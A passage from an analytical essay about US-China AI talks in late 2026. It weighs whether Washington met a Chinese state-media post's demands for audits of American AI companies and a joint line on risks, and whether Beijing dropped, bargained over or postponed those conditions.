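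Despite the lack of a record, officials may have held a working-level session without announcing it, or the governments may have counted the presidents' encounter in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Still, the Chinese state news agency reported the New York talks within a day, in an article that China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and the Commerce Ministry discussed them that week. Silence after a formal November session would therefore be a little surprising, so the more likely explanations are a low-level meeting, one held as part of the summit, or a delay.

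### Whether Washington answered either condition

Between the post and early December, the United States took no known step that met the demand for proof about its own companies. The September texts and the reports of Bessent's November speech mention no investigation, no audit and no disclosure of how companies identify their users.

Several developments came close without meeting the demand:

- Members of Congress considered compulsory disclosure and audits, but had not turned them into law.
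- Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies, under agreements that the government did not impose.
- Bessent proposed to exchange testing practices, which would describe American supervision without making it compulsory.

Trump's comments on guardrails suggested the opposite. Bessent was also unlikely to press for an investigation of Anthropic. Curi and Caputo write that he had helped ease tensions between the company and the administration after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. That may have made him better informed about frontier models, but a Chinese reader who accepted the post's argument would see it as further evidence that the company and the government were too close.

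Washington did slightly more about the demand for a joint line. It agreed to discuss risks with China, put closed American models on the agenda and accepted an incident channel. To use that channel, officials would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and their definition would identify at least one area of shared danger. It would not cover harder cases, such as chip exports, distillation or Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers. A country that reports an escaped model to its rival can still tighten export controls.

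### Dropped, bargained over or postponed

Beijing may have dropped the conditions, or it may never have adopted them. The speed of events supports the first explanation. He Lifeng travelled to New York, Xi endorsed the dialogue in person, and the Foreign Ministry listed it among the visit's achievements, all without visible American concessions on audits or domestic rules. But no Chinese official is known to have made the conditions a requirement for talks, and the two sides had been planning a September meeting since at least July. The post did not interrupt those preparations, and the government may have carried on with a plan that the writer had no power to change.

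The conditions could also have been a bargaining position. The post appeared shortly before the agenda was settled, and before the 2025 tariff talks the same account had published a demand that Beijing soon relaxed. The outcome partly fits this explanation, since China got a dialogue about benefits as well as risks and the Americans agreed to discuss closed models, but Beijing had been asking for a broad agenda since May. Showing that the post worked as a bargaining move would require evidence that Chinese negotiators raised its demands in New York or that Bessent changed the agenda in response, and no public account of the talks provides either.

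Or the talks may not yet have been "substantive" in the post's sense. The published record fits this explanation well. AI was one subject in a trade meeting, the leaders agreed to exchange views, and two months later the incident channel still had no public threshold, staff or procedure. Beijing could have held all of these meetings and still believed that serious negotiation over rules had not begun. But the writer never defined "substantive", so Beijing could apply the word to almost any meeting it wanted credit for and call the meeting preliminary if it disliked the result.

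The last two explanations are compatible, and together they fit the record better than the idea that Beijing made a firm demand and then abandoned it. A government that wanted a summit could let a state media account publish its grievances, attend the first meetings anyway, and keep the option of raising the grievances later. If the two governments later agreed on binding limits for models while American rules remained voluntary, that would be strong evidence against the claim that Beijing had only postponed its conditions. If Chinese officials refused to discuss such limits until Washington accepted audits, the post would look much more like policy than it did in September. By early December, the talks had not publicly reached the point where either could happen.
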